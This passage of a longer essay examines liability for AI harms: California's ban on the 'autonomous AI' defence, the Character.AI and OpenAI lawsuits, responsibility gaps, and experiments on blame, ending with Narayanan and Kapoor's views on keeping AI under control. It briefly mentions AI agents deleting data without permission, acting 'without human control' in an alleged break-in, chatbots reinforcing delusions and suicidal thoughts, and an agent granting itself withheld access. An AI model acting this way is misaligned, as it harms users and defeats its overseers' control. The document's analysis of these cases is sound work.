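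The committee knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, describes it more ambitiously in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), as a guardrail after cases in which AI "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". But a parent who sues over such a case must still prove everything the law required before. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

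The law still allows a defence based on foreseeability, which leaves a gap in the ban. A company may not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence, so judges will have to decide how to distinguish them. No court appears to have applied the section yet.

### Claims against chatbot makers

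The best-known American case against a chatbot maker depended on whether a chatbot is a product and whether its words count as speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become attached to a character on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia also sued Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had previously worked at Google.

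In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions in the conversations. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect. She also let Garcia pursue the claim that Google had helped develop the app. Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and had not designed or managed any part of the app.

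Each way of describing AI helped Garcia's side of the argument about speech. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia contrasted protected speech with a chatbot's predictive text, which is close to how *Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* said instead that developers set some rough parameters and then a chatbot is "on its own". That description weakens the developer's position here, though it would sound like an excuse for the developer in most disputes, because a company that did not decide what its chatbot would say can hardly call the result its own speech. Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, which partly avoids this problem.

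*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises Conway for "only a cursory analysis" of the free-speech questions. FIRE is right that she left the main question undecided. According to MLex, she told the company to come back with evidence that a chatbot's strings of words deserve protection.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and, according to ABC 17 News, four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the terms were not public. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Conway's order shows only that a maker can face trial over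 a chatbot's design, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

The lawsuits against OpenAI may yet produce a fuller ruling. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that it is still undecided whether the law can hold the developer responsible. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to earlier claims against Meta.

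A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing. Kahn did not need to decide what kind of thing ChatGPT is, because OpenAI could clearly lock the account.

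### When nobody foresaw the harm

Air Canada could have tested its chatbot against its own policy. It is harder to say who should answer when a learning system does something that nobody intended and that no reasonable test would have caught. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use the common name for this problem, a "responsibility gap", in which there is nobody whom others can hold accountable for a harmful action. The reasoning runs as follows:

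1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. A learning system can cause harm that its makers and users did not intend and could not have foreseen, even if they took care.
3. The system itself is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. Some harms therefore leave nobody to blame.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives some support to the second step, because it can produce methods that no engineer thought of. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, add practical reasons to expect such gaps. They argue that when an ordinary tool causes harm, people blame the user if it worked as specified and the manufacturer if it didn't. An autonomous agent may have no user at the time of the harm, and its manufacturer may be a scattered group of volunteer programmers who don't know how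 anyone is using it. If there is an owner, they can plead that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. Leibo and colleagues also imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

They propose borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court might likewise treat an ownerless agent as a legal person and seize its money. For agents with known owners, they suggest a version of the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings. The fund limited the owner's liability.

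The cap would suit owners better than victims. If an agent with a fund of $1 million caused $10 million of damage, its victims would recover a tenth of their losses. Leibo and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI agents, so their proposal to limit what owners owe deserves some suspicion for that reason too. They acknowledge that a few identifiable companies train the underlying models, but they assume these companies are already accountable and concentrate on the agents built on top. This leaves out much of what their critics would want to discuss. Their case is stronger for an agent whose owner can't be found, since somebody still has to be able to stop it and pay for its damage.

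Where there is an owner or maker, the law has long separated paying for a harm from deserving blame for it. An employer generally has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised that person well. A manufacturer can owe damages for some product defects without proof that it was careless. In both cases, the business profits from the activity, can insure against accidents and can stop if the cost is too high. So even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, that doesn't mean the victim should bear the loss.

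The second step is also weaker than it looks, because a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing any particular instance. Suppose an agent makes a damaging and unpredictable mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, and its maker sells ten million tasks a month. The maker can expect about a hundred such mistakes a month, even though it can't predict which customers they will harm. Similarly, a developer that knows its models sometimes surprise it has reason to expect more surprises. The remaining gap covers harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, from a company that took real care. Legislators can still make the company pay for that harm, but they would be deciding who should carry a risk, and the company might reasonably object that it did nothing wrong.

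### Agents and their principals

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argue that AI systems can have agency and that people remain responsible for what the systems do. Critics often treat these two ideas as opposites. They consider a system more agentic the better it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it, the more it affects the world without a person in between, the more it acts as if it pursues an objective, and the further ahead it plans. Agency in this sense does not require consciousness. A system that produces a literature review from only a topic has more agency than a search engine, which leaves its user to pick and read the papers.

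Chan and colleagues chose the word to correct what they see as a mistake among critics of AI, the assumption that developers fully control what they build. For example, they cite Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote that the designers of a computational artefact control its behaviour. Chan and colleagues agree with critics who warn that talk of AI agency can hide workers and decision-makers. But they disagree with critics who call AI agency a myth, arguing that people who rule it out in advance will not notice when they are handing decisions over to machines. On responsibility, they compare an AI system to an employee and its makers to employers, whom courts can hold liable for negligent hiring. That comparison is a little too lenient on the makers, because employers are liable for negligent hiring only if they were careless. The ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' mistakes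 fits the argument better.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that treating AI as a moral agent is unproductive. Dai takes three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai argues that a language model fails the last condition for most harms, because writing that one action is better than another is different from carrying it out. That was a fair objection to the chatbots of early 2024, but AI agents now delete files and send messages. Dai's other objection applies better to current systems. Holding someone responsible normally involves a penalty that shapes their future conduct, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. Developers can retrain it, but that is more like repairing a faulty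 product than penalizing someone.

Dai also uses an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If somebody ran the same program to calculate digits of pi, it would be doing that instead, so its purposes belong to its users. Dai thinks this is also true of models trained on a written constitution, because people wrote the constitution. Researchers who fear losing control of AI could accept all of this, since a system can do great damage while pursuing a purpose that somebody else gave it.

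Dai wants us to see an AI system as the outcome of a political process rather than as an agent. In that process, people with conflicting aims settle how the system should behave. The question is then whether the process was legitimate. Voters can accept losing an election because they accepted the rules beforehand. But raters may never have agreed to let companies turn their preferences between particular answers into general rules for a system that millions of others use. This criticism applies to decisions that courts rarely examine, such as who gets to choose a model's values, but it would have been of little use to Moffatt, who needed to know whom to sue.

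The two approaches are compatible on that narrower point, since neither makes the AI answer for harm. They disagree about whether the word "agent" helps people see a loss of control or distracts them from the people in charge. The lawsuits support Chan and colleagues' view, at least in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other groups joined in November, opens with the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents acted "without human control", and they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over it. If the companies replied that the agents acted alone, they would be repeating the accusation. Psychologists have tested whether people outside a courtroom also keep the company in mind.

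### Several companies, one harm

The excuse that an AI acted autonomously has done poorly so far. The only adjudicator known to have considered it called it remarkable and rejected it, and California banned it before any defendant there was known to have won with it. But Moffatt's case was about as simple as such a case can be. One company owned the website, a screenshot showed the false statement, and the correct policy was one click away.

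Agents often have many more contributors. Leibo and colleagues describe systems in which one company provides the base model, another trains it further, a third supplies data, and the customer provides the instructions and passwords. If such an agent empties a bank account, each contributor can blame the others. The model's developer may say the customer gave the agent too much access, while the customer may say the developer promised it was safe. AB 316 allows these arguments because each concerns the fault of another person or company.

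Google made this kind of argument in its reply to Garcia. It insisted that Character.AI was a separate company, and did not blame the chatbot. A trial might have shown how much responsibility a company bears for a product that its former employees built, allegedly with its help, but the parties settled first. That question will come up again whenever one company builds on another's model, and a ban on blaming the AI does not help a judge answer it.

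## An AI-made portrait and experiments on credit and blame

On 25 October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a blurry portrait of an imaginary Frenchman for $432,500, after presenting it as the work of an algorithm. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, used the sale to test whether describing an AI as an agent changes how people divide credit and responsibility among the humans involved. Other researchers have since run experiments on blame, with mixed results, several of which go against what critics of autonomy language would expect.

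### The people behind Edmond de Belamy

The portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, came from a Paris collective called Obvious, whose members were Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The discriminator receives both these pictures and real portraits, and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Where a painter would sign, Obvious printed part of the formula for this contest. Its core is:

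log D(*x*) + log(1 − D(G(*z*)))

Here D(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate for a real portrait *x*, and D(G(*z*)) is its estimate for a picture the generator made from random numbers *z*. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator rates real portraits at 0.9 and generated ones at 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If the generator's pictures become so convincing that the discriminator rates everything at 0.5, the sum falls to about −1.39.

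Christie's wrote in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind", and attributed a companion picture to a "GAN 'mind'". Obvious had adopted the motto "creativity isn't only for humans". Most of this language describes AI as autonomous, but a mind that isn't human is also close to what people mean by an alien mind.

The formula used as the portrait's signature was also other people's work. Ian Goodfellow invented the GAN, and Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala developed the version that Obvious used. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had written code for making Renaissance-style pictures with it and had put trained networks online. Obvious also used Barrat's program for collecting portraits from WikiArt. The training set held 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century, and the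 formula does not credit their painters. Epstein and colleagues point out that Obvious received all the money that went to the picture's makers, while Barrat and the researchers got none.

On the day of the sale, Barrat asked on Twitter whether he was crazy to think that Obvious had "really just used my network" (Fortune, 2018). He had released the code under an open-source licence, so the dispute was more about credit than permission. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*, Caselles-Dupré conceded that Obvious had changed only a small part of the code, but said that making it work had taken a lot of effort.

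In *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think*, Bailey (2018) quotes Barrat as saying that humans in such a project choose the data, design the network, train it and select from the results. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that giving the machine credit had been "clumsy communication" from a time when Obvious thought nobody was paying attention.

The case fits the charge of hidden labour well, except that Obvious lost neither money nor fame through the talk of a machine artist. That talk obscured people who had done earlier work, such as Barrat, who told Bailey that getting more credit did not matter much to him. He minded that an uninspired picture had drawn attention away from better artists. The charge of hype is harder to judge, because although the picture sold for more than 40 times its estimate of about $10,000, we can't tell from a single auction how much of that the buyer paid for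 the story about the algorithm.

### A tool called ImageBrush and an artist called SARA

Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a story modelled on the Belamy sale. In the first, 127 participants read about an AI called ELIZA. In the story, thousands of people upload photographs to a website, and a technologist, Timmy, writes the software. ELIZA, working with an artist named Alice, blends the photographs into a ghostly figure and adds it to a scene from the news. A curator, Casey, picks one of the pictures and takes it to auction. In one version the picture sells for $400,000, while in the other a court finds that it violates copyright and imposes a $400,000 fine.

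Participants rated the responsibility of the uploaders, Timmy, Alice, Casey and ELIZA on a scale from 1 to 7. They also divided the $400,000 award or fine among the humans. They then answered four questions about how smart ELIZA was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned what it was doing. Epstein and colleagues combined these answers into a score for how human-like each participant thought ELIZA was.

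Participants whose score was above the median rated ELIZA's responsibility at 4.75 on average, against 3.03 for those below it. The difference of 1.72 points is more than a quarter of the length of the scale. The *t* statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was 5.12, so the standard error was about 0.34 and the 95 per cent range for the difference was roughly 1.1 to 2.4 points. The gap is large, but it doesn't show which judgement came first. Someone might credit ELIZA with planning because they already held it responsible.

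Participants who saw ELIZA as more human-like also gave more responsibility to Timmy and the uploaders, and no less to Alice. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could hold the machine responsible without lowering their ratings for the people involved.

The second experiment, with 320 participants, varied the description of the software. One group read that the software, now called ImageBrush, was a tool that carried out simple commands from Alice, who planned the picture. The other read about SARA, a deep neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from Alice. The table shows what changed when participants read about SARA instead of ImageBrush. Its last column converts the *t* statistics into standard deviations, assuming two groups of equal size.

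| Outcome | Change with the agent wording | *t* (size only) | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI | More | 2.59 | 0.29 |
| Responsibility of the artist | Less | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Responsibility of the technologist | More | 3.16 | 0.35 |
| Artist's share of the award or fine | Less | 5.37 | 0.60 |
| Technologist's share of the award or fine | More | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The uploaders and the curator showed no clear change. The effects on the AI, the artist and the technologist did not depend on whether the story ended with an award or a fine.

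Epstein and colleagues had considered whether a more human-like AI would reduce the responsibility of every human involved. Instead, responsibility moved from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. In the present dispute the builders are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the agent wording increased the responsibility people assigned to the party that critics say it protects. Timmy is a lone programmer, though, and people may judge a corporation differently.

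The experiment's two texts describe different events as well as using different words, which is a serious problem for the argument about language. In one, Alice plans the picture, and in the other she gives minor help, so anyone who believed the second text had good reason to give her less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the AI's agent-like behaviour from the human-like language. Critics of the Belamy publicity complained that it misdescribed who did the work. To test that complaint, an experimenter would have to keep the division of work the same and change only the description.

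Of the 596 people who began the second experiment, 276 did not reach the final sample because they dropped out, failed an attention check, or for another reason. This would distort the result if the two texts led different kinds of people to drop out.

Throughout, participants held the artist most responsible, then the curator, the technologist and finally the uploaders, who supplied the data. The uploaders came last even when the story called the AI a tool and stated where the images came from. Plain wording may therefore do little for data workers and authors, whom people seem to rank low even when aware of them.

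Credit and blame don't always change together, so results about art may not apply to accidents. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports a study of 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a good text if the language model had been adapted to that user's earlier writing. The adaptation made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user for a harmful text, with a partial exception in China.

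### Blame for robots and algorithms

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer compared a robot with a person and a company. Their 513 American participants read about Shill & Co., a farming business where "Jarvis" manages the potato fields. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting firm called Jarvis Ltd. or a robot that makes its own decisions. In every version, Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Stuart and Kneer also varied whether Jarvis knew about this, and whether a dry season made many people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each participant read one of the 12 versions.

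What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants blamed the firm about as much as the human employee, and they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented illness, at least if the robot knew about the pollution. That last result only just passes the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.047) and needs repeating.

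Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone is hurt, people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible. If that is right, harm makes people think of the company, which is what critics want. But the participants never rated Shill & Co., the robot's owner, so nobody knows whether they shifted blame from the robot to the company.

The participants' view of the robot's mind also bears on the charge of mystification. They could say that Jarvis "knew" about the pollution, was aware of it, or merely "had information". They were no more likely to choose the cautious "had information" for the robot than for the person or the firm. People evidently attribute knowledge to machines without much prompting from company publicity, at least when a story presents the machine as a decision-maker.

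Experiments by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues come closer to what the critics fear. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, they told participants about companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. They reacted this way, however, because they thought an algorithm was less capable of a prejudiced motive. The company benefited because people saw less of a mind in its software, so a firm in that position would do better to call its system a neutral calculation than an alien intelligence.

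These two sets of experiments varied who or what acted, so they can't show the effect of describing the same system in different words. Experiments on driving add to the uncertainty. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more.

### Plain and human-like wording

To test the effect of wording, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems. Each article had a human-like version and a plain one with the same content. The human-like text on language models said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain text said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants read seven or eight pages and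 had to pass a reading test.

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for several harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The final sample had 815 people, including 97 who instead read articles warning of catastrophe.

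Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can also provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three rankings of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other.

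The catastrophe articles gave readers a more negative view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000), so a single reading session can change some opinions. But readers assigned roughly as much responsibility to users and developers as before.

The texts on recommendation systems come close to testing the rewrites that critics recommend. The human-like version calls these systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain one describes algorithms that companies use to make predictions and influence customers. Naming the companies did not raise developers in the ranking. Of the results so far, this is the hardest to explain for critics who expect a change of vocabulary to restore accountability.

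Critics can reply that Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about unrelated incidents, whereas Epstein and colleagues changed the account of the event that participants judged. A reader may forget how an article described language models by the time a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong hours, yet still react to a headline that blames a rogue agent for a particular loss. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of exposure, but critics who rely on this possibility need evidence for it.

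Hou and colleagues cite another result that fits poorly with the criticism. In a 2024 experiment, Nanna Inie, the critic Emily Bender and two others found that human-like descriptions of products made no overall difference to how much people trusted them.

Whether a story mentions the developer may matter more than how it describes the AI. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the chain of events lowered participants' ratings of the human user and left their judgements of the AI largely unchanged. The developer's own blame did not differ significantly between an AI with low agency and one with medium agency. However, one developer had ignored safety evaluations for profit and the other had never run them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of agency. The results still suggest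 that leaving the company out of a story mainly hurts the user, who then takes more of the blame.

### When jurors may not blame the AI

Courts don't assign an AI a share of the fault, and California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked what happens to the blame that people would otherwise have given the AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person, and divided the fault again among the other three.

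In the first round, 36 per cent of those who passed the checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One assigned it 65 per cent fault for deleting data without asking anyone, and put no separate blame on the company because it "wasn't directly involved". Critics warn about exactly this reasoning. Another blamed the AI for the deletion but added that it could do only what the company's settings allowed.

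In the first round, one juror assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Removing the AI and scaling up the other shares proportionally would give the victim 10 / 85, or 11.8 per cent, and the company 47.1 per cent. In the second round, the juror instead gave the victim 25 per cent and the company 30. If compensation for a $100,000 loss falls in proportion to the victim's fault, the victim would recover $75,000 instead of about $88,200.

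How often this happens depends on the standard. If the company should take on all the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee, it received too little blame in 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim or user received too much in 27 per cent. The lower figure is the better measure of a real shift, because the higher one includes people who only rescaled their numbers. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people change their answers whenever they repeat a task, and Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice under the same rules.

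The mock jurors' tendency to see a mind in the AI systems they use every day was at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to the AI. By contrast, Epstein and colleagues found a strong association in their first experiment, perhaps because those participants rated the mind of the AI they were judging. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, so they can't say whether the phrase "the agent went rogue" would have led jurors to blame the AI more. They do show that people who are forbidden to blame the AI don't necessarily blame the company instead.

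### The words people already use

Most people come to an experiment with a picture of AI already in mind. For *From Tools to Thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and gathered more than 12,000 responses over a year. The metaphors became warmer and more human-like during that time, and they helped predict how much people trusted AI and wanted to use it. This does not show that metaphors create trust, since people who already trust a chatbot may be more likely to call it a friend than a thief.

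AI professionals describe AI in a similar range of ways. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and finds descriptions ranging from a passive tool to a human-like "digital mind". The professionals used such descriptions to deal with hard questions, including who is responsible for AI's effects on society. If so, people's views of responsibility may sometimes determine how they describe AI, as well as being shaped by those descriptions.

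None of these experiments tests the word "alien". Most compare a tool with something more like a person, so we can't assume their results apply to an "alien" AI. An alien mind might seem less accountable than a human-like one because nobody expects it to share our morals. Calling AI alien might equally lead people to blame the company more, as they would blame someone who brought a dangerous animal into a town.

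An experiment could settle much of this. Participants would all read about the same event, such as an agent from an invented company, Acme, deleting a customer's records. The agent's abilities and permissions and the decisions of Acme's staff would stay the same, but each version would describe the agent differently, as ordinary software, a human-like assistant or an alien mind. Half of each group would read a version that names Acme, and the other half would read one that doesn't. A further version could call the agent an "agentic tool", a term that Freire and colleagues propose for a system that acts with some autonomy towards goals set by people.

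Researchers should first ask participants who ought to answer for the loss without listing possible answers, because a list that includes Acme would remind them that the company exists. Participants could then divide the responsibility. If "alien" lowers Acme's share even when the text names the company, the critics are right about the word. If Acme's share falls only when the text leaves it out, the omission explains the drop. If "alien" raises Acme's share, using the word helps to hold companies responsible.

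The experiment would need about 2,350 people, or 390 in each of the six main groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. The number needed in each group is about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*², where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Testing whether naming Acme changes the word's effect by 0.2 standard deviations would take twice as many people.

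Researchers would also have to measure more than what people say. All the experiments here record judgements about invented or simplified cases, in which the participants had nothing at stake. Even Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did not deliberate with one another or decide what a real victim would receive. A better study might let participants give part of their payment to a group that campaigns for stricter liability, or have them deliberate to a verdict. It could also follow them for several months to see whether repeated exposure changes how they vote or which AI products they buy.

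## "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The fullest account of AI available to critics who reject the word "alien" comes from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "a separate species", and compare it to electricity and the internet. Many people now see these two views as the main choices. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, opens by asking whether AI is a kind of alien mind or something more normal.

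Narayanan and Kapoor make one argument about how fast AI will change the world and another about who should be in charge of it. A reader can accept either without the other.

### Three claims in one phrase

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe current AI as a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. They predict that it will transform the economy over decades. And they say that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Each claim could be wrong without the others being wrong. If AI transformed the economy within two years, the prediction would be wrong, but the advice to stay in control would become more urgent.

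In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that powerful technologies have often had social effects that nobody foresaw, so they do not use "normal" to mean dull or predictable. For example, delusions among chatbot users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation with AI that many had warned about did not happen. They say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology", but that it would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

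They also restate in the guide their thesis that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. So individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene. Critics of the word "alien" can use this part of the argument most directly, because somebody makes a decision at nearly every link in the chain.

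### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technique such as a large language model. An application is a product that someone builds with it. Adoption is when people decide to use the product, and it can take far longer to spread through a society than the product took to build. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of a company that turns a language model into a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, software would be tailored closely to each person.

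The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them, and a better generator would not have sped up these changes much.

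Safety further slows the development and use of AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their mistakes can hurt people, a risk that was absent when AlphaZero mastered chess in hours.

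Even wide use can amount to little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours. That implies people were about 25 per cent more productive while using AI:

gain in productivity ≈ share of working hours × gain per hour of use

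At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 per cent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent. A better model can quickly raise the gain per hour of use, but the share of hours spent using AI depends on how millions of people organise their work.

This is also why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests what language models are good at. The work that matters most to lawyers, such as preparing a legal filing, is the hardest to test because it takes judgement and has no answer key.

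### Control without a match in intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine far more intelligent than any person would not necessarily be beyond human control, because the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, working with AI also makes people more capable, so the relevant comparison is between an AI alone and people who use AI.

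Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps. An AI gains power by becoming more capable, then uses that power in ways people can't stop. The two authors accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Risk-focused researchers doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power.

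Engineers can already do this by giving each program access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and having it shut down automatically when it crosses a threshold. If Acme, the invented company from earlier sections, never lets its agent delete records, the agent should be unable to delete them, however skilled it is at other things. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every step, because people who must approve everything soon stop checking. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

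Permissions are themselves software, so an agent that is good at finding security flaws might give itself the access that Acme withheld. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use the same skill to find the flaws first, and can also inspect the agent's internals. Their answer holds as long as the defenders do find the flaws first and can trust the AI that helps them.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from shocks it can't predict. It opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. Its example is phishing, in which criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so the paper would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. It also calls for governments to require reports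 of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers and fund early-warning systems. More controversially, it favours openly released models and competition, but acknowledges that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### Who stays in the picture

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the companies that develop and deploy AI should be primarily responsible for preventing accidents, but they don't expect goodwill to be enough. Owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants neglected safety while other people bore the cost, until regulation made the owners pay. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Waymo with the best safety record among self-driving car companies, and think its rival Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

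Narayanan and Kapoor also say more about writers than most AI forecasters do. They call many of AI companies' deals with news publishers exploitative, because the publishers can't bargain together, and suggest mandatory negotiation under a regulator. They would also consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They list worse labour conditions among AI's risks, but make no comparable proposal specifically for data workers.

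Yet Kapoor and Narayanan's approach can also move responsibility away from the companies that train the models. In the phishing example, they leave most of the work to email providers, browser makers and employers. They also warn against making model developers responsible for risks in particular settings that the developers could not have known about. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe limits on what AI companies may release as restrictions on people who are not directly responsible for the harm. That is a good argument about a maker of kitchen knives, who never learns what customers do with them, but it's less convincing about OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can lock an account. A company could avoid responsibility by calling its model "just a general-purpose tool" as easily as by saying "nobody understands this new mind".

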